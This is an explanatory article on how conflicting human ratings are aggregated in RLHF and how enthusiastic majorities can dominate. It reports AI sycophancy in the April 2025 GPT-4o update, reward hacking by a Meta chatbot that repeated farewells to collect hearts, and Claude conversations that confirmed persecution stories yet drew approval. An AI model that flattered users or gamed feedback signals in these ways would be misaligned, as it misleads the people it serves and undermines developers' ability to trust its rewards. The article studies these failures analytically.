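# Keeping enthusiastic majorities from dominating aggregated human feedback on AI behavior

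## How ratings of AI answers become one signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI models on people's judgments of their answers. In its simplest form, a person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices and adjust the model so that it more often writes the kind of answer people chose. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

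People who rate AI answers often disagree. An aggregation rule turns their judgments into one score, label or choice, and so determines whose judgments shape the model. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that AI developers usually merge conflicting preferences implicitly, or not at all.

The difficulty is sharpest with an enthusiastic majority: a group that dominates the result because it has more members, rates more often or rates more strongly. Such a group may simply have different tastes from everyone else. It may also be wrong about something that matters, while a few of the other raters know better. (A rater is anyone whose judgment of an AI answer enters the data, whether a paid annotator, a user, a volunteer or an expert.)

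### From a choice between two answers to a trained model

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a recipe that OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a separate reward model, which predicts how well people would rate an answer. Finally, they train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is now one of several stages of training. For mathematics and code, developers also use rewards that a computer can check without human ratings. Human judgment remains important for style and for preferences that are hard to put into a formula.

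Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of ratings. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model replies only "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the user to check recent sources, since political positions change. The rater prefers the second answer. The training data includes only the question, the chosen answer and the rejected one, so the record is the same whether the rater knew the right name or merely thought the longer answer looked more careful.

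To learn from such records, the reward model gives each answer a number, its score. The Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons, connects the scores to the choices. If answer A has the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, then

P(a rater prefers A to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

The chance that a rater prefers A depends only on how far A's score is above B's. It is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A leads by one point, and 88% if A leads by two. Adding a hundred points to both scores doesn't change this chance, so a score has meaning only relative to other scores.

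Developers fit the reward model by making the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. If the model scores the chosen answer two points above the rejected one, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores the chosen answer two points below, the loss is about 2.13, and training pushes the two scores towards the opposite order. When two raters make opposite choices between the same two answers, no scores can fit both choices, and their effects on the scores partly cancel.

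The formula allows for disagreement, but Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the standard approach treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy observations of one shared truth. Dissent is therefore recorded the same way whether it comes from carelessness or knowledge.

Other kinds of feedback are handled slightly differently. Raters may score each answer from 1 to 5, and developers can then pair the highest-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one and proceed as before. A click on a thumbs-up button comes with no second answer to compare, so the reward model estimates the probability of a click. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes doing this at Meta with the heart that users can attach to its chatbot's replies. Users give one to about 0.1% of messages. The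 researchers assembled a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and labeled each reply 1 if it had a heart and 0 if not. An answer that a user liked but gave no heart therefore gets the same label as one the user hated.

In the last step, developers use the scores to change the model's behavior. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes, the model writes responses to a prompt, training scores them using reward signals, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model. The reward model only approximates human judgment, so optimizing too heavily for it produces answers that score well without being good.

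The strength of training greatly affects how often a model gives the answers that a minority of raters prefer. Halpern and colleagues set out an idealized version of this step, in which an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(β × score), where β is the strength of the training. Suppose two answers are equally likely at the start and their scores are half a point apart. By the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap corresponds to 62 raters in 100 preferring the first. With β at 1, the trained model favors the first answer by about 1.6 to 1, much as the raters did. With β at 10, it favors the first by about 148 to 1, so it almost never gives the answer that 38 in 100 raters preferred.

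### Where the judgments come from

Paid raters supply much of the data. Anthropic wrote in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that it engages workers through data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. According to Lambert, developers buy comparisons in weekly batches, with long written instructions for the raters, and even a smaller contract can cost about half a million dollars. He leaves open whether the raters follow those instructions or their own values.

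Users are a second source. Some click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and some pick between two replies shown side by side. OpenAI used thumbs data as an additional reward signal in an April 2025 update, which it withdrew within days because the model had become too flattering. Users also vote on public sites, the best known of which is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models and may declare a tie.

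Experts also judge answers, mainly where mistakes are dangerous. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, more than 260 physicians gave feedback on model outputs over 600,000 times in two years. Physicians also write realistic health scenarios to test the models, according to OpenAI executives cited in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*.

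A developer that draws on several sources also aggregates them when it decides how much each will count. Han and colleagues combined their model of users' hearts with a helpfulness model and a safety model, both trained on the judgments of paid annotators. Without holding a vote on the weights, they gave helpfulness 0.7, safety 0.3, and hearts 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Users gave 28% more hearts to the version with the highest weight on hearts than to the version trained without them.

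### How one group comes to dominate

The simplest way for a group to dominate is to have more people. If 60 raters prefer one style of answer, 40 prefer another, and each rates once, the 60 win under any rule that decides by the number of raters on each side.

A group can also prevail by rating more often. The usual loss is a sum over comparisons that ignores who made each one. Suppose ten keen raters judge 50 pairs of answers each, while 90 others judge two pairs each. The ten contribute 500 comparisons and the 90 contribute 180, so a tenth of the raters supply nearly three quarters of the data. InstructGPT's team corrected a similar imbalance among prompts. Its raters ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Nine answers yield 36 pairs and four yield only six, so the team averaged the loss over each prompt's pairs to keep longer rankings from counting for more. Developers could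 do the same for each rater's comparisons, provided they know who made each one.

The strength of raters' preferences can also affect which answer comes out ahead, depending on how developers use it. Suppose three raters give answer A a 5 and answer B a 1, while five raters give A a 3 and B a 4. Most raters prefer B, but A has the higher average, 3.75 against about 2.9. The most common practice, Lambert writes, is to keep only which answer each rater preferred and discard how strongly. Meta's Llama 2 was an exception. Its loss included a margin that depended on the strength of the preference, so training pushed the two answers' scores further apart when the preference was stronger. Meta dropped the margin in Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements from it.

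These routes need different remedies. Capping the number of ratings per person doesn't reduce the influence a group gets from being larger, and discarding the strength of each rating doesn't limit people who rate all day. When ratings are voluntary clicks, the last two routes are hard to distinguish because users with mild opinions may never click.

### Different tastes and better knowledge

Minority preferences are a smaller group's differing values or tastes, not mistakes. For example, some users want short, formal answers when most want long, friendly ones. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that these mismatches add up, so a user in the minority on formality, detail and communication style gets a model that fits badly in all three respects. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) likewise treats some disagreement as a sign of several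 acceptable answers, which a single pooled reward hides.

Minority expertise is knowledge that only a few raters have about whether an answer is correct or safe. For example, a pharmacist might reject a pleasant answer because it gives the wrong dose of a drug, an error the other raters lack the expertise to catch. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the preference for fluent wrong answers among the common errors in rating data, and suggests fact-checking and expert labels to counter it. Training on comparisons does not remove the error by itself because, as Lambert notes, the chosen answer is only the one the rater thought was better than the others shown, and all of them may be wrong.

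A rule that treats one of these minorities well can fail the other. When raters differ in taste, a reasonable aim is to give each group influence in proportion to its size, or to let each have the style it likes. If a developer used the first approach for the dose, the pharmacists would have little influence over a matter of fact. Under the second, the people who like friendly answers would get the wrong dose. When raters differ in knowledge, a few people need to be able to overrule many. If that rule also governed tone, a handful of pharmacists could impose dry prose on everybody, though their taste in prose deserves no more weight than anyone else's. Developers cannot tell from the votes alone whether a disagreement is about taste or knowledge, and one rater can reject an answer for both reasons.

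Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters may also disagree because they read the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Other raters have no settled opinion and answer because the task requires it. In experiments on two datasets, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Some apparent majorities therefore rest on ratings that carry little information. A better aggregation rule can reduce the influence of these ratings but cannot supply opinions that raters don't have.

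### One hundred raters and a wrong dose

The rules can be compared using an invented case. A user asks an AI model how much of a medicine to take. Answer A is warm and reassuring but gives the wrong dose. Answer B is dry but correct. One hundred raters each choose one answer. They belong to two groups that usually disagree about AI answers, and ten of the raters are pharmacists.

| | Raters | Choose A | Choose B | Pharmacists, all choosing B |
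|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 6 |
| Group 2 | 40 | 15 | 25 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 65 | 35 | 10 |

A leads by 65 votes to 35. Each person has one vote of equal weight, so A leads only because more people chose it. Ten of the 35 votes for B come from pharmacists who recognized the error. The other 25 may reflect caution, luck or a preference for plain prose. Only four of those 25 come from group 1, and 21 come from group 2.

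The ratings don't show which raters are pharmacists. A developer with millions of ratings on every subject often won't know who the pharmacists are or that this question needs them. If it knew both, it could ask them directly, as OpenAI asks physicians.

Four kinds of aggregation rule handle such a vote differently. Majority voting takes the answer that more raters chose. Bridging-based ranking, which social media platforms use to select fact-checking notes written by their users, ranks items by support from raters who usually disagree with one another. Reputation weighting gives raters more or less influence according to their past performance, for instance on gold questions, test items with known correct answers. Peer prediction doesn't require a known correct answer and scores raters by how informative their reports are about other raters' reports. A related method has raters forecast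 the vote, then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people chose than the raters predicted.

Two tests apply to all of these rules. The first is resistance to manipulation, or how much a person or group can gain by voting insincerely, opening extra accounts or coordinating with others. A rule is strategyproof if no rater gains by reporting something other than their true judgment, though one person with fifty accounts may still be a problem. The second test is how much influence a minority with expertise can have. In the example, this means whether the ten pharmacists can make B win, and what information the rule would need about them or everyone else to allow it. The two tests conflict, since a rule that lets ten pharmacists overturn a lead of thirty votes may give the same power to ten people who can pass for pharmacists.

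## Majority voting and pooled preferences

The case for majority voting rests partly on fairness. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule for choosing between two options that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds to every change of vote in the right direction, so that one extra vote breaks a tie. With two options it is also strategyproof, since voting for the one you like less can only help that option.

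A second argument is that majorities tend to be right. It goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785.

### When a majority is likely to be right

Condorcet's jury theorem concerns a vote between two answers, one of which is correct. Voters choose independently, and each has the same probability of choosing the correct answer. If that probability is above one half, a larger group is more likely to produce a correct majority, and the chance of a correct majority approaches certainty as the group grows. If it is below one half, a larger group is less likely to produce a correct majority. Later versions allow voters to differ in accuracy, as long as their average accuracy stays clearly above one half.

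If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote among three people is right 65% of the time, among 11 about 75%, and among 101 about 98%. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote among 101 is right about 2% of the time.

The wrong-dose example fails the accuracy condition, since only 35 of the 100 raters chose the correct answer. Recruiting another thousand raters from the same population would make a majority for the wrong dose more certain.

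Independence is harder to check. Suppose raters are right 70% of the time on four questions out of five, but only 20% of the time on the fifth, where a fluent but false answer misleads most of them. Their overall accuracy is still 60%. A majority of 101 would now be right on almost all of the ordinary questions and wrong on almost all of the misleading ones, so it would be right about 80% of the time instead of 98%. Adding more raters would not improve on that, because extra votes only cancel out mistakes that different people make on different questions.

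Raters who work from the same instructions and like the same confident tone probably share many of their mistakes, which makes a lopsided vote weak evidence that the winning answer is correct. The theorem also gives every vote equal weight, which is not optimal when a developer knows that some raters are more accurate than others (see "Weighting raters by their track record").

### How training enlarges a majority

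Developers who train on pooled comparisons may never count a vote, but the training has much the same effect as an election. Take the 100 choices between A and B, and let d be the amount by which A's score exceeds B's. The Bradley–Terry loss is

−65 ln P(d) − 35 ln(1 − P(d)), where P(d) is the predicted chance that a rater prefers A.

The loss is smallest when P(d) = 0.65, so the gap d is ln(65/35), or about 0.62. At this stage the reward model matches the vote, predicting that 65% of raters will prefer A.

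The next step is to train the language model on these scores. With a coefficient λ on the penalty for departing from the starting model (one divided by the training strength β used earlier, so a smaller λ means stronger training), the idealized result is

final odds of A against B = starting odds × e^(d/λ).

If the two answers start out equally likely and λ is 0.1, the trained model's final odds are (65/35)^10, or e^6.19, which is about 490 to 1 in favor of A. Users would see the other answer about one time in 500, even though 35 of every 100 raters wanted it.

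| Vote for A | A's share of output, λ = 1 | A's share of output, λ = 0.1 | A's share of output, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 100% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 100% |
| 65% | 65% | 99.8% | 100% |

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the case in the last column as its motivating example. Without a penalty, the model always gives the answer that leads, however small the lead. A few raters changing sides can then switch the model entirely from one answer to the other, so the result is fragile as well as one-sided.

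With λ at 1, the model's output matches the vote. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves a broader result of this kind. It assumes that each person's liking for an answer is a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer, and that the model faces the same mix of questions in training and in use. It compares a model fitted to pooled choices with a lottery that draws one rater for each question and follows that rater's choice. Raters who supply more of the comparisons are more likely to be drawn. Over the whole mix of questions, each person's expected benefit is the same under the model as under the lottery.

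Weaker training therefore preserves more of a minority's influence, but it also does less to correct the starting model's faults.

### The Borda count

When developers sample more than two answers to a question, as they usually do, pooled training follows the Borda count, a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century. Each rater ranks the answers, and an answer gets one point for every rival ranked below it. An answer's total, as a share of the maximum possible, is the chance that a randomly drawn rater prefers it to a randomly drawn rival.

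Halpern and colleagues give a short proof of the connection. The proof assumes that comparisons are unlimited and that the reward model can give each answer any score, independently of the others. The scores that minimize the loss then make each answer's predicted average win rate equal to the average win rate raters gave it. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking the answers by score is the same as ranking them by Borda count.

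With two answers, the Borda winner is the majority winner, but adding a third answer can make them differ. Suppose the developer also samples a slightly clumsier copy of B that gives the same correct dose, and every rater prefers B to the copy.

| Raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | A | B | Copy of B |
| 35 | B | Copy of B | A |

A gets 130 points, B gets 135 and the copy gets 35. If raters compare every pair equally often, the fitted score for B is about 0.08 above A's, up from 0.62 below it before the copy was added. Raters still prefer A to each of the other answers by 65 to 35, but B wins because it beats the copy so easily. The correct dose is ahead only by luck, because a clumsy copy of A would have increased A's lead instead.

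The example violates two standard requirements, or axioms, for voting rules. Condorcet consistency requires that an answer win if it beats every other answer head to head. Robustness to clones requires that adding a near-duplicate answer leave the scores of the existing answers almost unchanged. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists both failures among the known faults of the Borda count that preference training inherits. Clones matter more here than in ordinary elections because language models produce paraphrases so easily. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight in the loss to answers that resemble many others, but someone must still decide how to measure similarity.

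More surprisingly, pooling can violate unanimity, the requirement that an answer every rater prefers to another should score higher. The Borda count meets this requirement, but a real reward model may not, because all its scores depend on the same parameters and can't be set separately. When those parameters can't fit every comparison, training favors the comparisons that affect the loss most. Researchers have constructed cases in which a reward model that is linear in fixed features scores one answer above another even though every rater prefers the other. These cases prove that the failure can occur but don't show how often it does in practice.

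Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before they fit the reward model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of head-to-head contests they win. In the example, A wins both of its contests, so the copy of B no longer matters. But the vote also removes the 35 people's disagreement from the training data. If A and B are the only answers, widening the gap between their scores now always lowers the loss, so the gap grows until something other than the loss stops it.

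Head-to-head majorities can also form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which no set of scores can represent. Nash learning from human feedback avoids scores and looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average. When majorities form a cycle, it spreads its choices across the answers. But Kim and colleagues point out that when there are only two answers, it always chooses the one the majority prefers, even if that majority is only 51%.

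The Borda count gives minorities some protection. An answer scores well if most people rank it above most alternatives, so strong opposition from one group can lift a compromise above a divisive favorite. Critics reply that this rewards blandness. The method is reasonable for settling matters of tone, provided the model's sampled answers include a compromise. It is little help in settling the dose, because an answer halfway between the right dose and a wrong one is also wrong.

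### Keeping disagreement in the training data

If flattening disagreement loses information, keeping it should produce a different model. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany. Each participant read five AI responses to prompts about gender and rated each response on five qualities, including toxicity and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. Many of the responses were offensive because an uncensored model had written them. The study used 1,761 different prompt–response pairs, each rated by an average of 3.1 people, and raters of the same response disagreed about 85% of the time.

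The researchers then prepared the 5,475 toxicity ratings in five ways and trained seven small and medium-sized models on each version. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' responses from 0 to 1. The changes below are relative to the untrained models.

| Treatment of disagreement | Labels for each response | Change in toxicity |
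|---|---|---|
| Keep all ratings | About three on average | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | One | −0.229 |
| Take the most common rating | One | −0.158 |
| Take one rater's rating | One | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous responses | One, for a minority of responses | −0.039 |

Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did, and about six times as much as requiring full consensus did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a useful signal, and that majority voting and consensus filtering suppress minority perspectives.

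Part of the gap may come from the amount of data. Keeping every rating leaves roughly three times as many labels as keeping one per response. The consensus set was even smaller. If raters disagreed about 85% of the responses, only about 260 of the 1,761 would have remained. The paper doesn't report the exact sizes of the five training sets. The researchers equalized the number of ratings in a separate comparison of demographic groups, but here the method of handling disagreement determined how much data remained. The poor result for consensus could therefore reflect a shortage of examples as much as the loss of dissent.

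The comparison between averaging and majority voting is more informative, because both leave one label per response. Averaging still reduced toxicity by 45% more than majority voting, though the number of training pairs built from those labels may have differed somewhat. Averaging also performed almost as well as keeping every label, with about a third as many, so the number of labels alone can't explain the results.

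A likely reason is that an average preserves some of the strength of an objection. Suppose three people rate their agreement that a response is toxic on a scale from 1 to 5, and their ratings are 2, 2 and 5. The most common rating is 2, which means "not toxic", but the average is 3, which is neutral. One strong objection changes the label, which helps a minority with a serious complaint and anyone who exaggerates equally. The study's test of rating scales fits this explanation. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with a five-point scale but by only 0.198 when the researchers reduced the ratings to two categories.

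This design also put majority voting at a disadvantage. With two or three raters and five possible ratings, often no single rating was the most common, and the researchers broke ties at random. This may be why majority voting did barely better than taking one person's rating. A vote among 50 raters could perform differently.

A toxicity score doesn't measure whether minorities were treated fairly. To measure that, the researchers would have had to ask members of each group whether the trained model served them better, or check how often it followed a dissenting rater. A fall in toxicity also favors some groups' views over others'. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating, and models trained on women's ratings were less toxic than models trained on men's. If the dissenters on some response found it harmless, a less toxic model has moved away from their view. The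 experiment also had no correct answers to check the raters against, so it provides no evidence about expertise.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, offers more direct ways to protect minorities. One is the maximin principle, which means choosing the outcome in which the worst-off group fares as well as possible.

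*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies it to language models. The paper first shows that a single reward model learns an average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the feedback. It then proves that the gap between this average and a distinctive group's preferences has a lower limit, which rises as those preferences become more unusual and as the group's share of the feedback shrinks.

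Their experiment with film reviews shows that a minority's preference can lose even when nobody opposes it. The majority wanted positive reviews, the minority wanted short ones, and each group hardly cared about what the other wanted. Short, positive reviews would have pleased everybody, but training on one pooled reward produced reviews that were very positive but not short.

The proposed remedy first sorts the feedback into groups and fits a reward model to each. It alternates between assigning each set of choices to the reward model that best explains it and refitting each reward model to the choices assigned to it. The language model then learns to maximize the lowest of the groups' expected scores, with the usual penalty for moving far from the starting model.

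In the dose example, group 1 chose A by 50 to 10, which gives A a lead of ln(50/10), or 1.61. Group 2 chose B by 25 to 15, so B leads by 0.51 in that group. This calculation sets each group's less-preferred answer at zero and ignores the penalty. If the model writes A with probability q, group 1 gets 1.61q and group 2 gets 0.51(1 − q). The lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at q = 0.24. The wrong dose would then appear in 24% of answers, compared with 99.8% under pooled training.

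That figure depends on where each group's zero is set. Bradley–Terry scores have meaning only relative to one another, so the votes don't determine the zero. If each group's scores average zero instead, the maximin solution is to write A half the time. Developers who use maximin must therefore decide how to compare one group's satisfaction with another's.

Anonymous votes are not enough to identify groups of raters with different preferences. With only one comparison per person, a population that is indifferent between two answers looks the same as one split evenly between people with strong, opposite preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to recover the different types of rater, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured.

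Wojtowicz and colleagues treat maximin as an extreme case of a more flexible rule, under which the developer maximizes total welfare but lets nobody fall below a set floor. Maximin sets that floor as high as possible. They calculated the effects for 2,387 people who had rated AI responses, using preferences estimated from each person's choices. Pooled training left some people worse off than if the model had chosen between the answers at random. Setting a floor prevented this but reduced average welfare, and higher floors reduced it more. Most of the loss came from protecting a small number of people whose preferences conflicted with everyone else's. When the floor protects individuals, a few unusual raters can therefore have a large effect on the model, and the method doesn't test whether their objections are sound.

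### Giving each group its share

A second approach gives each group influence in proportion to its size. The simplest version draws a rater at random and uses that rater's favorite answer. If 35% of raters like B best, B appears 35% of the time.

Pairwise comparisons don't always reveal what share of people like each answer best, so Kim and colleagues use an upper limit on that share. For each answer, they find the rival against which it does worst. The people who like the answer best would all choose it over that rival, so their share of the population can't exceed the answer's share of that vote. The method gives each answer a probability in proportion to this limit.

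In the original example, the limits are 65% for A and 35% for B, so the output matches the vote. The clumsy copy of B doesn't change this, because it loses to B unanimously and gets a limit of zero. If raters liked a copy exactly as much as B, both versions would have a limit of 35%. After rescaling, A would fall to 48% and the two correct answers would rise to a combined 52%. Proportional training is therefore still sensitive to some duplicates, but it limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences, which is the subject of "False and duplicated votes in open rating systems".

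Proportionality conflicts with majority rule. Kim and colleagues prove that no method can always choose the answer that wins every head-to-head vote and also guarantee every group even a fixed fraction of its proportional share. They added a setting that adjusts the balance between the two aims and tested it on 1,297 people's preferences among 20 films. They scored proportionality by the worst-served group, from 0 if some group gets nothing to 1 if every group gets at least its full share. Standard training scored 0, though people preferred its choices to a random film 78% of the time. The fully proportional setting scored 0.49, but people preferred its choices to a random film only 60% of the time.

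The results for language models were less clear. In a test with a three-billion-parameter model and two styles of answer, the proportionality score rose from 0.38 to 0.50, while the trained model's win rate against the original model barely changed. In a second test, which used levels of expertise instead of styles, the score rose only from 0.13 to 0.14. GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences in both tests, so neither shows how human minorities would judge the result.

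### Why fair shares do not reveal expertise

For matters of taste, both approaches improve on a system that turns a 65% majority into 99.8% of the output, because people who like short answers would at least sometimes get them. In the dose example, proportional training gives 65% of users the wrong amount of medicine, and maximin gives it to between a quarter and a half in the calculations above. Even that improvement is partly accidental, because Group 2 happened to favor the correct answer. If the smaller group had liked A and the larger group B, maximin would have given the wrong dose the same protection.

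The pharmacists are divided between the two groups, and each group's reward model gives their votes the same weight as anyone else's. With enough medical questions, a sorting algorithm might group these ten people together because they often vote alike, and give them their own reward model. Maximin would then protect their view of the dose. But it would also protect the view of ten people who consistently favored a quack remedy, because their votes would form an equally distinct pattern.

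## Who chooses to rate and what their enthusiasm rewards

Paid raters judge the answers a developer assigns to them. Users choose which answers to rate, and most rarely rate any, so user ratings come from people who had a reason to click. That reason often depends on what they thought of the answer. This self-selection, combined with intensity (how often or how strongly a person rates), can make a minority view look like the majority view before a developer applies any aggregation rule.

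### How a fifth of the users can outweigh the rest

Suppose 200 users of a chatbot like effusive answers and 800 like plain ones. Each user reads 100 answers. Users in the first group rate ten each and users in the second rate two each, so the first group, a fifth of the users, supplies 2,000 of the 3,600 ratings, or 56%.

In general, if a group makes up a share s of the users and rates k times as often as everyone else, its share of the ratings is

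ks / (ks + 1 − s).

If a group makes up a share s of users and its members rate k times as often as everyone else, it supplies more than half of the ratings once s is above 1/(k + 1). For example, a group whose members rate five times as often supplies most of the ratings once it makes up more than a sixth of users.

Capping the number of ratings per person may not help. Suppose each of these 1,000 users read one answer, with the same 10% and 2% chances of rating it. The developer would expect about 20 ratings from the small group and 16 from the large one, and a cap would not change those totals because nobody would have rated more than once.

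The answer itself also affects who rates it. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) write that typically few users rate, and those who do are mostly very pleased or, more often, displeased. They cite a deployed system from their own earlier filing, in which 34% of ratings were positive, although they estimated that 83% of the answers were satisfactory. The 83% comes from their correction method, not from asking users who didn't rate. If that estimate is right, dissatisfied users were about nine and a half times as likely to rate as satisfied ones.

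The ratings alone can't confirm this. Suppose 10,000 answers receive 34 thumbs-up and 66 thumbs-down. Those counts could result if 34% of users were satisfied and everyone was equally likely to click, or if 83% were satisfied and the unhappy ones were far more likely to click.

Morandi and Viswanathan tested their correction on simulated ratings. The method sorts conversations by topic, estimates satisfaction within each topic, and weights each estimate by how common the topic is among all conversations, rated or not. The raw average missed the true figure by 25 to 43 percentage points. The corrected estimate missed by 4 to 13 points when the researchers supplied rough assumptions about how readily users respond, but other versions without those assumptions missed by 22 to 33 points. They suggest that operators can get the assumptions from the feedback itself, but a surplus of thumbs-down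 could mean either that users are unhappy or that they are just quick to complain.

Even a perfect correction would recover only what all users think, and in the dose example they would still favor the wrong dose by 65 to 35.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

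According to OpenAI's account, published on May 2, the update combined several changes, including the thumbs signal, better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested individually. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift.

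Giving more weight to a second reward signal can change which answer wins, even if the primary signal stays the same. As an invented example, suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.2 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has half the weight of the primary signal, the candid answer wins by 1.1 to 1.05. If the two have equal weight, the flattering answer wins by 1.5 to 1.2. OpenAI's account doesn't give the real weights.

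Before launch, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. But some of the experienced staff who try out each new model reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off. Their impressions were the only grounds for holding back the update. OpenAI launched it, citing the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

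In this case, a small number of experts lost out to a larger group of users. The testers knew OpenAI's written guidelines for model behavior well, and a few of them sensed a fault that users in the A/B test had either missed or enjoyed. The decision-makers gave favorable numbers more weight than the testers' vague worry.

The pharmacists in the dose example can name the error, but the testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI also had no launch test for sycophancy, so it had no measurement to back up their unease. Giving experts more weight (see "Weighting raters by their track record") would have helped only if the company had been willing to act on an unexplained impression.

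In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) argues that the episode came from mistakes in training and measurement, not a deliberate attempt to make ChatGPT more addictive. He argues that AI researchers are used to improving whatever they can measure, and that nearly all the measurements looked good in this case. He can see why a frustrated user would click thumbs-down, but wonders who regularly clicks thumbs-up. He also quotes OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. Thumbs data always comes from the person who wrote the prompt, who knows best what they wanted but can also be flattered by the model.

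Users also helped expose the problem. OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25, and spent two days watching early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B test results are good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight and announce even subtle updates. In some cases, it planned to let volunteers try a model before launch. These volunteers would also be self-selected, though their comments may be more informative than clicks.

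### What hearts reward

In an experiment at Meta, Han and colleagues raised the weight on heart clicks while keeping the weights of the helpfulness and safety models fixed. They tested each version on at least a million user prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Helpfulness score | Safety violations in testing | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
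| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The farewells are a case of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. Users tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who were still talking. Both versions trained on hearts also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them. In a conversation about medicine, such a model could fail to ask about the patient's age or other drugs.

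Hearts seemed a sensible signal because new users who gave them more often were more likely to remain active in their second week, and this link was stronger than for thumbs-up. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score also had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. But the model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual replies, and the researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for tone or style. Its accuracy in predicting users' enthusiasm is therefore no evidence that it can detect a factual error such as a wrong dose.

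The signal also came from few people. Hearts were so rare that a 28% rise meant only about 28 more per 100,000 messages. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, but the chatbot also became more cheerful with people who wanted other things from it. A heart has no negative counterpart, so a pharmacist who saw the wrong dose could only withhold one, as most satisfied users also do.

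### When approval is a warning

Some of the users who most approve of an answer may be the ones it serves worst. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic and academic researchers, looked for conversations with Claude that could distort users' beliefs or take over their personal judgments and decisions. In some, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. In others, it wrote messages to partners or relatives that users sent word for word, which some later regretted. Among conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up at a higher rate than the baseline.

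Severe cases were rare, at fewer than one conversation in a thousand even for the most common type. The comparison doesn't prove that the harmful features caused the approval, and the researchers acknowledge that people may want to defer to an adviser. But users usually rate a conversation before its consequences arrive, so a thumbs-up can't reflect them.

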